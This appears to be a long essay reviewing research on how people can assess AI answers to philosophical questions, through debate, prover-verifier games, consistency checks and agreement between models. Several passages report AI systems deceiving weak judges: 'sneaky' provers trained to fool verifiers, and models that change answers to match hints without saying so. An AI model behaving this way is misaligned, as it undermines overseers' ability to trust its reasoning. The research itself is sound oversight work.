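*Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?* (Meng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared AI and human answers to philosophical questions each year from 2023 to 2025. Eleven professors each answered one question a year, and that year's model answered all the questions. A panel that began with 16 philosophy students, professors and other graduates then rated the answers out of five without knowing who had written them.

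| Year | Model | Average rating of AI answers | Average rating of human answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 |

In 2025 the AI's answers scored higher on every quality the panel rated, including philosophical depth (4.1 against 3.7) and originality (3.8 against 3.6). Yet in interviews, members of the panel said that AI lacked both. They may have been prejudiced against AI in the interviews, or its polished prose may have misled them when they rated the answers without knowing which were the AI's.

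The results are hard to interpret because the study was small and the professors may not have tried very hard. Participants received 40 yuan (about $6) a year. Some of the raters were undergraduates grading professors, which makes this an odd test of whether experts prefer AI philosophy, though graders in the ladder also assess work above their own level. The panel rated the answers on their quality as philosophy, so the scores don't show which answers were true.

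Readers can also miss serious faults in the text they prefer. *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing* (2025) compared reactions to one AI-written text and one human-written text. About 54% of readers preferred the human text, and they mistook its digressions for smooth, coherent reasoning. Readers who thought the AI text was at least as good mistook its invented evidence for real research. The study used only one pair of texts, so it is only an illustration.

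Stronger evidence about current models may come from the first AI Philosophy Competition, which closed to entries at the end of October 2026, with results due at the end of January 2027. Entrants submitted essays written mainly by AI, and the judges include well-known philosophers such as David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. In *AI Philosophy Competition* (Leiter Reports, 2026), the philosopher Brian Leiter approves of the judges but notes that they lean towards technical areas of philosophy, where one might expect AI to do better. The judges also know that every essay is mostly AI-written, so the competition won't provide a blind comparison with human work.

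### Arguments written for weaker judges

AI safety researchers have studied whether a weak judge can assess a stronger AI's arguments. They have mostly used questions with known answers, because otherwise they couldn't tell how often the judge was right.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether solutions to grade-school mathematics problems were correct. They also trained "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept, and "sneaky" provers to write incorrect ones that would fool it. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate on the sneaky prover's. According to The Decoder, people made nearly twice as many errors on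 solutions by a model trained only to be correct as on solutions by one trained with the verifier.

The provers wrote clearer solutions but were less accurate than a model trained only for correctness. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* proposes training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that it is easy to check.

The method might help with philosophical writing, but developers need an answer key to run it, because they reward the helpful prover for correct solutions and the sneaky one for incorrect solutions. If two AIs argued for and against totalism, developers wouldn't know which was the sneaky one.

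In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. Its proponents hope that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears only one AI, and that AI may be arguing for the wrong answer. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested both methods with people judging claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known developments in science and technology as topics. Its experiments involved 507 people, and Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

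| Experiment | Judge | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | People | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | not tested |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 84.4% → 76.6% |

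Debate clearly helped people. But Carro and colleagues arranged for about half of their judges to start with a false belief about the topic, which left a lot of room for improvement. The 57.6% accuracy is also not far above the 50% expected from chance. When the researchers combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 after debate was not statistically significant.

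Consultancy did not help in either experiment, and it may get worse as AIs improve. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 finding that judges agree more often with stronger consultants and become less accurate as a result. The finding matters for philosophical advice because most people consult one AI at a time.

Carro and colleagues also had panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discuss it, with some judges told to hold false beliefs. When all seven were copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. A ladder whose graders were all copies of one model could therefore lose good answers through discussion.

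Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied why debate helps only in some cases. One AI wrote a program or solved a logic puzzle, another criticized its answer, and a weaker AI judged whether the answer was correct. Criticism helped in three of the five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked the criticism. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism rather than check it. A single critique helped about as much as a full debate.

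Elasky and colleagues haven't tested whether this holds in subjects where nobody can run such a check. A critic of a computer program can name an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through what happens. A critic of a moral theory can also give a counterexample. For instance, average utilitarianism implies that we should add people to a world where everyone is in agony, as long as the new people suffer slightly less. But judges can only assess such a counterexample by consulting their own intuitions, and intuitions about the repugnant conclusion conflict.

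Theoretical results about debate don't remove this difficulty. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains that formal analyses of debate define what is correct by a few human judgements, then prove that debate catches claims that conflict with those judgements. If a totalist and a critical-level theorist supplied different judgements, each could get a perfect guarantee for a different answer.

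The paper treats the human as a checker who can make mistakes. Its guarantees depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries out the check wrongly. Suppose these rates are 30% and 10%. A false claim then survives one check at most 40% of the time, and five independent checks at most 0.4⁵, or about 1%, of the time. But whoever uses the method has to supply the two rates, and nobody knows them for the population question.

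### Flaws that neither side can find

Debate has a further problem when arguments are long. Suppose an AI defends a false conclusion with 100 plausible steps, one of which is flawed, and the AI doesn't know which. Its honest opponent may be sure the conclusion is false but unable to find the mistake. If the opponent attacks a step at random, it has a 1% chance of picking the flawed one. It will look to the judge as if the opponent has no answer. Beth Barnes called these obfuscated arguments in 2020, and Cooper and colleagues think they may be an even bigger problem in philosophy than elsewhere.

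Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate in 2025 to deal with arguments whose flaws are hard to find. One AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate moves to that smaller claim. The estimator can doubt the whole argument without finding the flaw. For example, if it rates each of 100 steps as 98% likely and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

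To show that an honest AI can win without far more computing power than its opponent, the proof assumes that the answer doesn't depend on tiny changes in these probabilities. But if the estimator had called each step 99.9% likely, the chance that all of them were true would have been 90%. Philosophers often build arguments of this kind deliberately. Arrhenius's chain of populations lowers people's well-being in many small steps that each seem harmless. Someone who rejects the result may be unable to say where the argument goes wrong, and a very small doubt about each step could justify rejecting it.

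### Reasoning that a model leaves out

An AI's written reasoning may not show why it reached its answer, even if a reader can follow it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions along with hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured one of the answers. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time. DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may mention such influences more often.

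*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* gives more recent but indirect evidence about philosophical judgements. It compares how models scored critiques when they wrote out their reasoning first and when they didn't. Writing it out reduced the ranking error of Claude Opus 4.8 by about 23% and that of Qwen 3.6-27B by about 8%, so the models could make most of these judgements without written reasoning. Readers therefore can't assume that the written reasoning produced the verdict, though this doesn't prove that the reasoning was misleading.

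A complete argument is sound if its premises are true and its conclusion follows, whatever influenced the AI that wrote it. Those influences matter when a reader relies on the AI's judgement to fill a gap in the argument. For example, an AI might say that it has weighed the objections to totalism and found them unconvincing. If it favours totalism because the user seemed to, its verdict is no evidence that the objections fail, even if every sentence in its explanation is true.

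### Whether authorship is evidence

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that it also matters who wrote an argument (*A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, Daily Nous, July 2026). He agrees that authorship doesn't affect whether an argument is sound, but readers have limited time and expertise, so they need evidence about which arguments are worth studying and how far to trust the details. He thinks a human expert's authorship provides such evidence, even if an AI could have produced exactly the same text. An expert who chooses every word draws on sensitivities that she may not know she has, and she can easily lose these if she only reads and approves an AI's draft.

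One reader of Daily Nous described reading without this evidence. He used to assume that a difficult passage would make sense if he worked at it, but when he found a passage by Claude hard to follow, he had no confidence that it made sense at all.

Schwitzgebel's argument relies on his claim that human experts think better than current language models, which may stop being true, if it hasn't already. If AIs became more reliable philosophers than people, the same argument would favour AI authorship. Another commenter, Dale Miller, suggested that publication in a leading journal is such strong evidence of quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote the article. Somebody else replied that published articles vary a lot in quality and that the author has usually thought about the subject far longer than the reviewers have.

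Authorship would still matter even if AIs became better philosophers than people. A philosopher who spends years defending totalism has usually tried to find out whether it is true, and her failure to find a fatal objection is some evidence that there isn't one. An AI can defend either side on request, as Claude Opus 4.5 did for Carro and colleagues. Suppose a reader finds its arguments convincing for 90% of true conclusions and 80% of false ones. If someone asks it to defend a conclusion that is 50% likely to be true, and the reader finds the argument convincing, his confidence should rise only to about 53%. He would learn more by asking for the best case on each side and working out for himself where they conflict.

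## Consistency checks on chess engines and forecasters

People can test an adviser without judging its arguments by asking it several related questions and seeing whether the answers could all be true together. This is called a *consistency check*. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes using such checks on AI systems that do a task better than any person, because nobody can grade those systems' answers directly.

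### Finding errors without an answer key

To build a check, the tester looks for inputs that stand in some relation P that people can recognize, where P guarantees that the true answers stand in a relation Q. For two inputs x₁ and x₂ with unknown true answers y₁ and y₂,

P(x₁, x₂) ⟹ Q(y₁, y₂).

If a model's answers are inconsistent with each other, at least one of them is wrong. Fluri and colleagues gave the example of a model that forecasts a 50% chance of Argentina winning the 2026 World Cup. A team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage, so the model's forecast for Argentina surviving it must be at least 50%. If that forecast is 40%, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

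The method also works where people disagree about the right decision. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects, then asked again with each suspect's criminal record made better or worse. In 78 cases the model refused bail but would have granted it to the same suspect with a worse record, which we can recognize as a mistake without a theory of when bail should be granted.

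Failed checks set a minimum for a model's error rate. If 20% of separate pairs of yes-or-no answers fail a check, at least 10% of the answers are wrong. But a model that passes every check could still get every answer wrong.

### Rotating the chessboard

Leela Chess Zero is a free chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to 1 (a certain win). Few people could say whether a rating of 0.3 is right, but a beginner can see that some positions must have the same rating. Fluri and colleagues used four such checks:

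- **Board transformations.** If there are no pawns and no player can castle, rotating or reflecting the board changes nothing that matters.
- **Position mirroring.** Giving White's position to Black and Black's to White leaves the player to move with the same prospects.
- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, making it shouldn't change the rating.
- **Recommended moves.** Playing the move that Leela itself rates best shouldn't change the rating much.

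| Check | Positions tested | Ratings differ by more than 0.05 | By more than 0.25 | By more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large failures were rare but could be serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move its estimate fell to zero, because White now had a chance to checkmate.

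Letting Leela search eight times as many positions before giving a rating reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also searched for failures with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered positions and kept those with the most inconsistent ratings. It found nine times as many of the largest discrepancies as random sampling did, but fewer small ones. Ratings differed by more than 0.75 in 0.09% of the positions it tried, compared with 0.01% of random positions. A tester who asks an AI philosopher only ordinary questions could similarly miss its worst contradictions.

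Fluri and colleagues see flaws like these as a major barrier to trusting AI with critical decisions, but Leela had them and still played better than any person. A failed check shows that an answer is wrong, not that a person would have done better. In chess, people can test whether they do better by playing against the engine. Philosophy has no equivalent test, so it's hard to know how much a few contradictions should count against an AI that otherwise seems wise.

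### Ten rules for a forecaster

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) asked whether consistent forecasters are also accurate. They tested models that are now well out of date, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. They generated groups of related questions, asked a model each question separately, and checked the answers against ten rules of probability.

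They measured each violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model. Suppose a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. A trader could sell the model a bet on each outcome, priced at 50 and 60 cents and paying $1 if correct. The trader would collect $1.10 and pay out $1 whatever happened, for a profit of 10 cents.

Paleka and colleagues used a market in which prices move as the trader bets, which makes the profit smaller. A trader who moves the price of a bet from *q* to *p* gains log(*p*/*q*) dollars if the bet wins and log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)) if it loses. Here the trader does best by moving the two prices to 44.95% and 55.05%, which add up to 100%. If the event happens, the first bet wins and the second loses, so the profit is

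log(0.4495/0.50) + log(0.4495/0.40) ≈ 0.01,

or about one cent. The profit is the same if the event doesn't happen. The researchers counted any guaranteed profit of a cent or more as a failure. By this standard o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models they tested, failed the simplest rule, about an event and its negation, on more than half of the questions.

Once the outcomes were known, they could also compute each model's Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the outcomes, where lower is better. The table shows how strongly violations of each rule correlated with worse Brier scores across models. A correlation near 1 means that more consistent models were also more accurate.

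| Rule | What the probabilities must satisfy | Correlation, prediction-market questions | Correlation, questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and not-P add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of P get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, Q is at least as likely as P | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P plus Q equals "P or Q" plus "P and Q" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
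| And | "P and Q" is no likelier than either, and at least P plus Q minus 100% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as either, and at most P plus Q | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | "P or Q" equals P plus "Q but not P" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P times "Q if P" equals "P and Q" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same for three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P is the average of "P if Q" and "P if not Q", weighted by how likely Q is | 0.20 | −0.11 |
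| All ten combined | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The 0.92 correlation is impressive, but it is the best of ten results and so probably overstates the relationship. The conditional rule held up fairly well on the second set of questions, while the negation rule went from useful to misleading. Part of the correlation also arises because more capable models do better on tasks in general. Models' error rates on a general knowledge test unrelated to forecasting had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with their Brier scores on the same two sets.

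Current models still fail such checks. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall within various ranges. All 15 gave probabilities that a trader could exploit for a guaranteed profit. The size of that profit varied by a factor of about 100 between models, and the more consistent models tended to be more accurate (the two rankings had a correlation of 0.91). The accuracy figures are a little uncertain because some of the models may have seen the outcomes in training.

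The most consistent model was GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Even its forecasts became much less consistent when the person asking added that they felt optimistic or that their gut feeling was 70%. Mentioning that their phone battery was at 70% also reduced consistency. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions about a stock in a single message, the inconsistency almost disappeared. Anyone checking an AI's philosophical views this way should therefore ask the questions in separate conversations, since a model that sees them together can adjust its answers to fit each other.

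### Making forecasts consistent

Attempts to make forecasters more accurate by making them consistent have had mostly discouraging results, even if consistent forecasters tend to be accurate. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) support this approach in *Position*, arguing that developers should train language models for self-consistency in general.

Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Its serious failures on negation fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, while its failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a program that replaced GPT-4o mini's forecasts on related questions with the prices a trader would have moved them to. This made the forecasts more consistent on the rules the program used, but didn't reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate. A forecaster can pass the negation,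 paraphrase and expected evidence checks by answering 50% to every question.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, compared several ways of correcting a forecaster built on GPT-5.1.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in failures to add up to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Move to the nearest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Ask GPT-5.1 to reconcile its forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |
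| Train a second model on past outcomes, with a penalty for inconsistency | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same training without the penalty | −9.7% | −52% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction did little for accuracy or harmed it. Training produced the large gain in accuracy, which was about the same without the penalty for inconsistency. The second model learned from actual outcomes, with the help of the first model's written reasoning. In philosophy nobody has outcomes to train on, so only the first two methods would be available.

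The first method has a modest guarantee that, as long as the true answers are consistent, moving a model's answers to the nearest consistent set never increases their total squared error. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least one point and a 50% chance of winning by at least five. The nearest consistent probabilities are 45% for both. If the true chances are 40% and 30%, the correction makes the correct first forecast wrong, but the total squared error still falls from 0.040 to 0.025. The guarantee covers only the total, so the correction can easily worsen the one answer somebody wanted.

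### Are chickens conscious?

The same rules apply to probabilities about philosophical questions. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model would answer yes to claims such as "large language models are conscious" and to their negations.

Other rules can expose less obvious conflicts. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious only if the creature is in some way aware of being in that state. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines evidence about animals and AI under various theories. It puts the probability that chickens are conscious at 0.2 assuming a higher-order theory, and at 0.82 under an approach that emphasizes having a body and acting with it.

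Suppose a language model gives similar figures when someone asks it four questions in separate conversations (the answers are invented):

- The probability that a higher-order theory is right is 50%.
- If one is right, the probability that chickens are conscious is 20%.
- If none is right, the probability that chickens are conscious is 80%.
- The probability that chickens are conscious is 70%.

By the rule of expected evidence, the last answer should be

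0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5,

so the four answers can't all be right. Changing any one of the first, second or fourth answers would remove the conflict:

| Answer that changes | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| A higher-order theory is right | 50% | 17% |
| Chickens are conscious if it is | 20% | 60% |
| Chickens are conscious if it isn't | 80% | 120%, which is impossible |
| Chickens are conscious | 70% | 50% |

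Someone deciding how much to spend on hen welfare wants to know whether to use 70% or 50%. Two of the three repairs keep the 70%, and choosing among them requires a view about theories of consciousness. The check is still useful because it shows that the model's confidence about chickens is inconsistent with its confidence about the theories, and a person can now ask the model about that.

A measure based on bets can be applied to a question that nobody can settle, even though no bet on it would ever pay out. Andrews and Sarkar show that, for ordinary unconditional probabilities, the guaranteed profit in their version of the measure equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest consistent ones, where distance means the largest change to any single probability. This distance does not depend on anyone learning the answer.

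### A consistent utilitarian and a consistent Kantian

*Incoherent by Design?* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2026) describes a woman with severe dementia in the last days of her life. Every morning she wakes up terrified and asks for her husband, who died five years ago, and her child tells her that he is at the grocery store. A utilitarian would approve of the lie because it spares her pain. A strict Kantian, who holds that lying is always wrong, would condemn it but might allow the child to change the subject.

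Suppose two AI advisers hold these views and answer as follows (again, the figures are invented):

| Check | Questions | Utilitarian | Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Is the lie permissible? Is it impermissible? | 95%, 5% | 5%, 95% |
| Paraphrase | Is it permissible, as the child tells the story? As a nurse tells it? | 95%, 95% | 5%, 5% |
| Consequence | Is the lie permissible? Is anything other than telling her the truth permissible? | 95%, 97% | 5%, 80% |

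Both advisers pass every check, but they can't both be right about the lie. More questions wouldn't help, because any theory that doesn't contradict itself will pass every possible consistency check if it is applied carefully enough. Some checks can't distinguish a set of answers from its exact reverse. If a forecaster replaced every 90% with 10%, every 80% with 20% and so on, its answers would still pass the negation, paraphrase and and-or checks.

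Dogmatists may even find the checks easier than thoughtful people. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% is consistent. Similarly, an adviser that is certain of totalism only has to work out what totalism implies, while one that divides its confidence among several theories has to keep many more probabilities consistent.

A filter for consistency can therefore leave people no better off. Suppose 40 of 100 advisers are consistent utilitarians, 40 are consistent Kantians and 20 are muddled and no better than a coin toss. Whichever theory is right about the lie, 50 of the 100 give the right answer. The check removes the muddled advisers, and 40 of the remaining 80 are right, so the chance that a given adviser is right is still 50%.

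### When passing is evidence

Passing consistency checks counts in a model's favour when the mistakes people are worried about would have produced contradictions. Carelessness and sensitivity to irrelevant details usually produce them, so a model that passes many varied checks is probably not making many mistakes of those kinds. But the checks cannot detect a false moral premise that a model applies carefully, because it produces no contradictions.

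All the questions in Paleka and colleagues' forecasting study had resolved by late August 2024, so the researchers could measure how consistency correlated with accuracy instead of guessing how often inaccurate models would pass the checks. They also wrote 3,000 checks on questions that resolve by 2028, when somebody can repeat the comparison. The questions about the lie and the repugnant conclusion have no date by which events will settle them.

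The correlation between consistency and accuracy only partly carried over from one set of forecasting questions to the other, which is a reason to doubt that it carries over to philosophy. Consistency under the conditional rule was a good sign of accuracy on both sets, while consistency under the negation rule was a useful sign on one and a misleading sign on the other. The researchers could tell which rules to rely on only because they knew the outcomes.

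People can learn more from consistency checks when they combine them with moral answers they are already sure of. For example, an adviser that accepts average utilitarianism must either accept what the theory implies about worlds of agony or contradict itself, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the problem. Philosophers have long used counterexamples in this way. But the method can only rule out theories that conflict with something people are sure of, and totalists and critical-level theorists have each come to accept the conclusions that critics offer as counterexamples to their theories.

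### Moral verdicts on the same conduct

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) applied consistency checks to the models' moral judgments. They took 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had four models from 2024 and 2025 judge who was at fault, and then judge rewritten versions of the same stories.

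Small changes, such as removing a sentence or altering an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5% of the verdicts, about as many as changed when the researchers asked the same question again. Retelling the story from a different point of view, or without the forum's usual style, changed 24.3%. If each retelling describes the same conduct as the original, and that conduct has only one right verdict, then at least 12% of the verdicts in these comparisons were wrong.

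The researchers also moved their instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers normally put standing instructions. This alone changed 22.5% of the verdicts on a sample of the original posts. For GPT-4.1 it changed 39%, although that model had been the steadiest of the four when asked the same question repeatedly. Four models that reason at length before answering weren't clearly steadier.

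Newer models may be more consistent. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same verdict on both wordings of at least nine of the ten scenarios. But ten pairs is a very small sample, and the older models were also largely consistent when the wording changed only slightly.

A change of verdict is also harder to interpret here than in chess. The rules of chess guarantee that rotating a board without pawns makes no difference, but whether two moral cases are equivalent can itself be a moral question. In one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's examples, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine makes her anxious. When he ended his story with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", instead of asking whether he was in the wrong, three of the four models switched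 from blaming nobody to blaming him. Someone could argue that this seemingly irrelevant change matters, because a person's failure to doubt himself is evidence about how he behaved. The problem is worse for philosophers' cases. Anyone who tests whether an AI gives the same verdict on killing someone and on letting someone die has already taken a side on whether the difference matters.

Nokhiz and colleagues looked for contradictions in models' answers within a single ethical theory. They covered deontology (duty-based theories such as Kant's), utilitarianism and virtue ethics, and for each they wrote three questions about each of four scenarios. Three small open models answered every question. The researchers then translated the answers into modal logic and compared them in pairs.

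They report contradiction rates of up to 78%. The highest rate was for the woman with dementia, where seven of the nine pairs of answers to questions phrased in terms of duty contained contradictions. Across all four scenarios, they found contradictions in 9 of 36 pairs for deontology, 7 of 36 for utilitarianism and 3 of 36 for virtue ethics.

Some of these contradictions are debatable. In one pair, the morality of the lie depended on motives and consequences in the first answer and on weighing honesty against harm in the second. Nokhiz and colleagues present this as a conflict, but many people would agree with both answers. The questions also hinted at a theory without naming it, so a model that changed its emphasis may never have been applying that theory.

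Removing such inconsistencies wouldn't by itself make a model's moral views better. Training on moral argument may not remove them, since *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that such training made language models decisive but easily swayed.

### The price of clean water

Economists have long had to judge answers they can't check. To find out what cleaner rivers are worth to people, they ask households how they would vote on a cleanup that raised their taxes. There is no market price to compare the answers with, so economists test whether the answers change when they should. They call an answer valid if it measures what it is supposed to, which is not the sense in which an argument is valid.

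Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, gave a published survey of this kind to six models. Each model advised a household of four on whether to vote for a cleanup at annual taxes from $20 to $3,000. The researchers made the models advisers because a person who offers less money for a larger cleanup might just be confused about their own wishes, whereas an adviser who recommends this has made a mistake. They tested whether:

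- support fell as the tax rose;
- a cleanup was worth at least as much as a smaller one that it included;
- a distant river was worth less than the local one;
- a whole region was worth at least as much as the local area inside it;
- richer households were willing to pay more.

The models performed very differently on these tests. For a household with an income of $75,000, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended voting yes every time in the first round, even at $3,000 a year. In five of eight comparisons, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o valued the whole region less than the local area within it. The two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, passed every test of this kind that the researchers could score.

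Yet those two models gave different advice. For a modest improvement to the local rivers, Sonnet 5's votes implied that the household should pay up to about $1,155 a year, and Terra's implied about $1,623. At a tax of $1,400, Sonnet 5 would usually recommend voting no and Terra would usually recommend voting yes. People in the original survey valued the same improvement at about $316 on average. Across all the scenarios, Sonnet 5's values were about four times the human ones and Terra's were about six times. The human average may be too low, since people may undervalue clean rivers, but the two models can't both be right about how this household should vote at $1,400.

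Alexander and Kling conclude that passing these tests is necessary for trusting a model's judgment but isn't enough, because a model could pass by following a rule of thumb. For example, it could recommend paying up to 2% of income for any cleanup that includes the local rivers and 1% for any other. That rule would pass all five tests even though it ignores how clean the water would become. Sonnet 5 and Terra evidently did something more sophisticated, since they usually assigned higher values to larger improvements, but the tests can't show whether they weighed the benefits well or only used a better rule of thumb.

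## Agreement between separately trained models

If Sonnet 5 and Terra had recommended the same vote on a $1,400 tax, many people would have found the advice more convincing. Scientists often give weight to this kind of agreement. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* mentions the physicist Jean Perrin, who argued that atoms exist because thirteen different ways of measuring Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance) gave about the same result. That agreement would be hard to explain if there were no atoms.

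Bentham's Bulldog hopes for something similar in philosophy. There are many ways to be wrong about a moral question, so if AIs with different reasoning rules all reach the same answer, its truth would explain their agreement. He would also combine different methods of making AIs good at philosophy and trust the results where the methods agree. He points out that anyone who knows enough biology can see that evolution is true, and suggests that enough philosophical skill might likewise let anyone see which moral theories are true.

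Carl Shulman told Wei Dai that he thinks AI will make cross-examination, consistency checks and forecasting so easy that people can apply them to every subject, including philosophy, and that he expects strong convergence as a result. Dai said he would discount much of this optimism until he saw a detailed account of how it would work.

### The arithmetic of agreement

Suppose two advisers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent. Both are right 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both are wrong 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. When they agree, the probability that they are right is

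0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 84%.

If they share all their errors, they always agree, and they are still right only 70% of the time.

Most real advisers fall somewhere in between. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often two advisers with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ are wrong together:

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)),

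where *r* is the correlation between their errors. For the two advisers above, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 71% | 78% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 74% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% |

For two advisers of a given accuracy, the more often they agree, the less evidence their agreement provides. When they disagree, each has a 50% chance of being right. If each is right 70% of the time and their correlation is 0.6, agreement raises confidence in either answer by only four points, while disagreement lowers it by 20.

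Agreement is stronger evidence when there are more possible answers. If the advisers choose between five theories, and their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the four wrong ones, they pick the same wrong theory about 2% of the time. When they agree, they are right about 96% of the time. But if one wrong theory is so tempting that everyone who makes a mistake picks it, the figure falls back to 84%.

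For a larger group, we can work out how many independent advisers it is worth. If *n* advisers make errors of the same typical size and every pair has correlation *r*, the variance of their average error is (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n* times the variance of one adviser's error. With *m* independent advisers it would be 1/*m* times. Setting these equal gives the effective number of independent advisers:

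*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten models with an error correlation of 0.6 are therefore equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent models. Adding more models hardly helps, since even a million would be equivalent to less than 1.7. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the example of twelve evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9. Averaging their judgements reduces random noise to 29% of one evaluator's, so the group's verdict looks much more precise. But it is almost as biased as one evaluator's, because averaging the twelve removes bias only about as well as 1.1 independent evaluators would.

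### How alike models' mistakes are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, pairs of models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

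Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, made errors that were more alike. So did more accurate models, even after the researchers accounted for company and architecture.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time would be expected to agree on at least 81% of questions. The researchers therefore measured how far agreement exceeded the level expected from independent models of the same accuracy, as a share of the largest possible excess. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More capable models made more similar mistakes.

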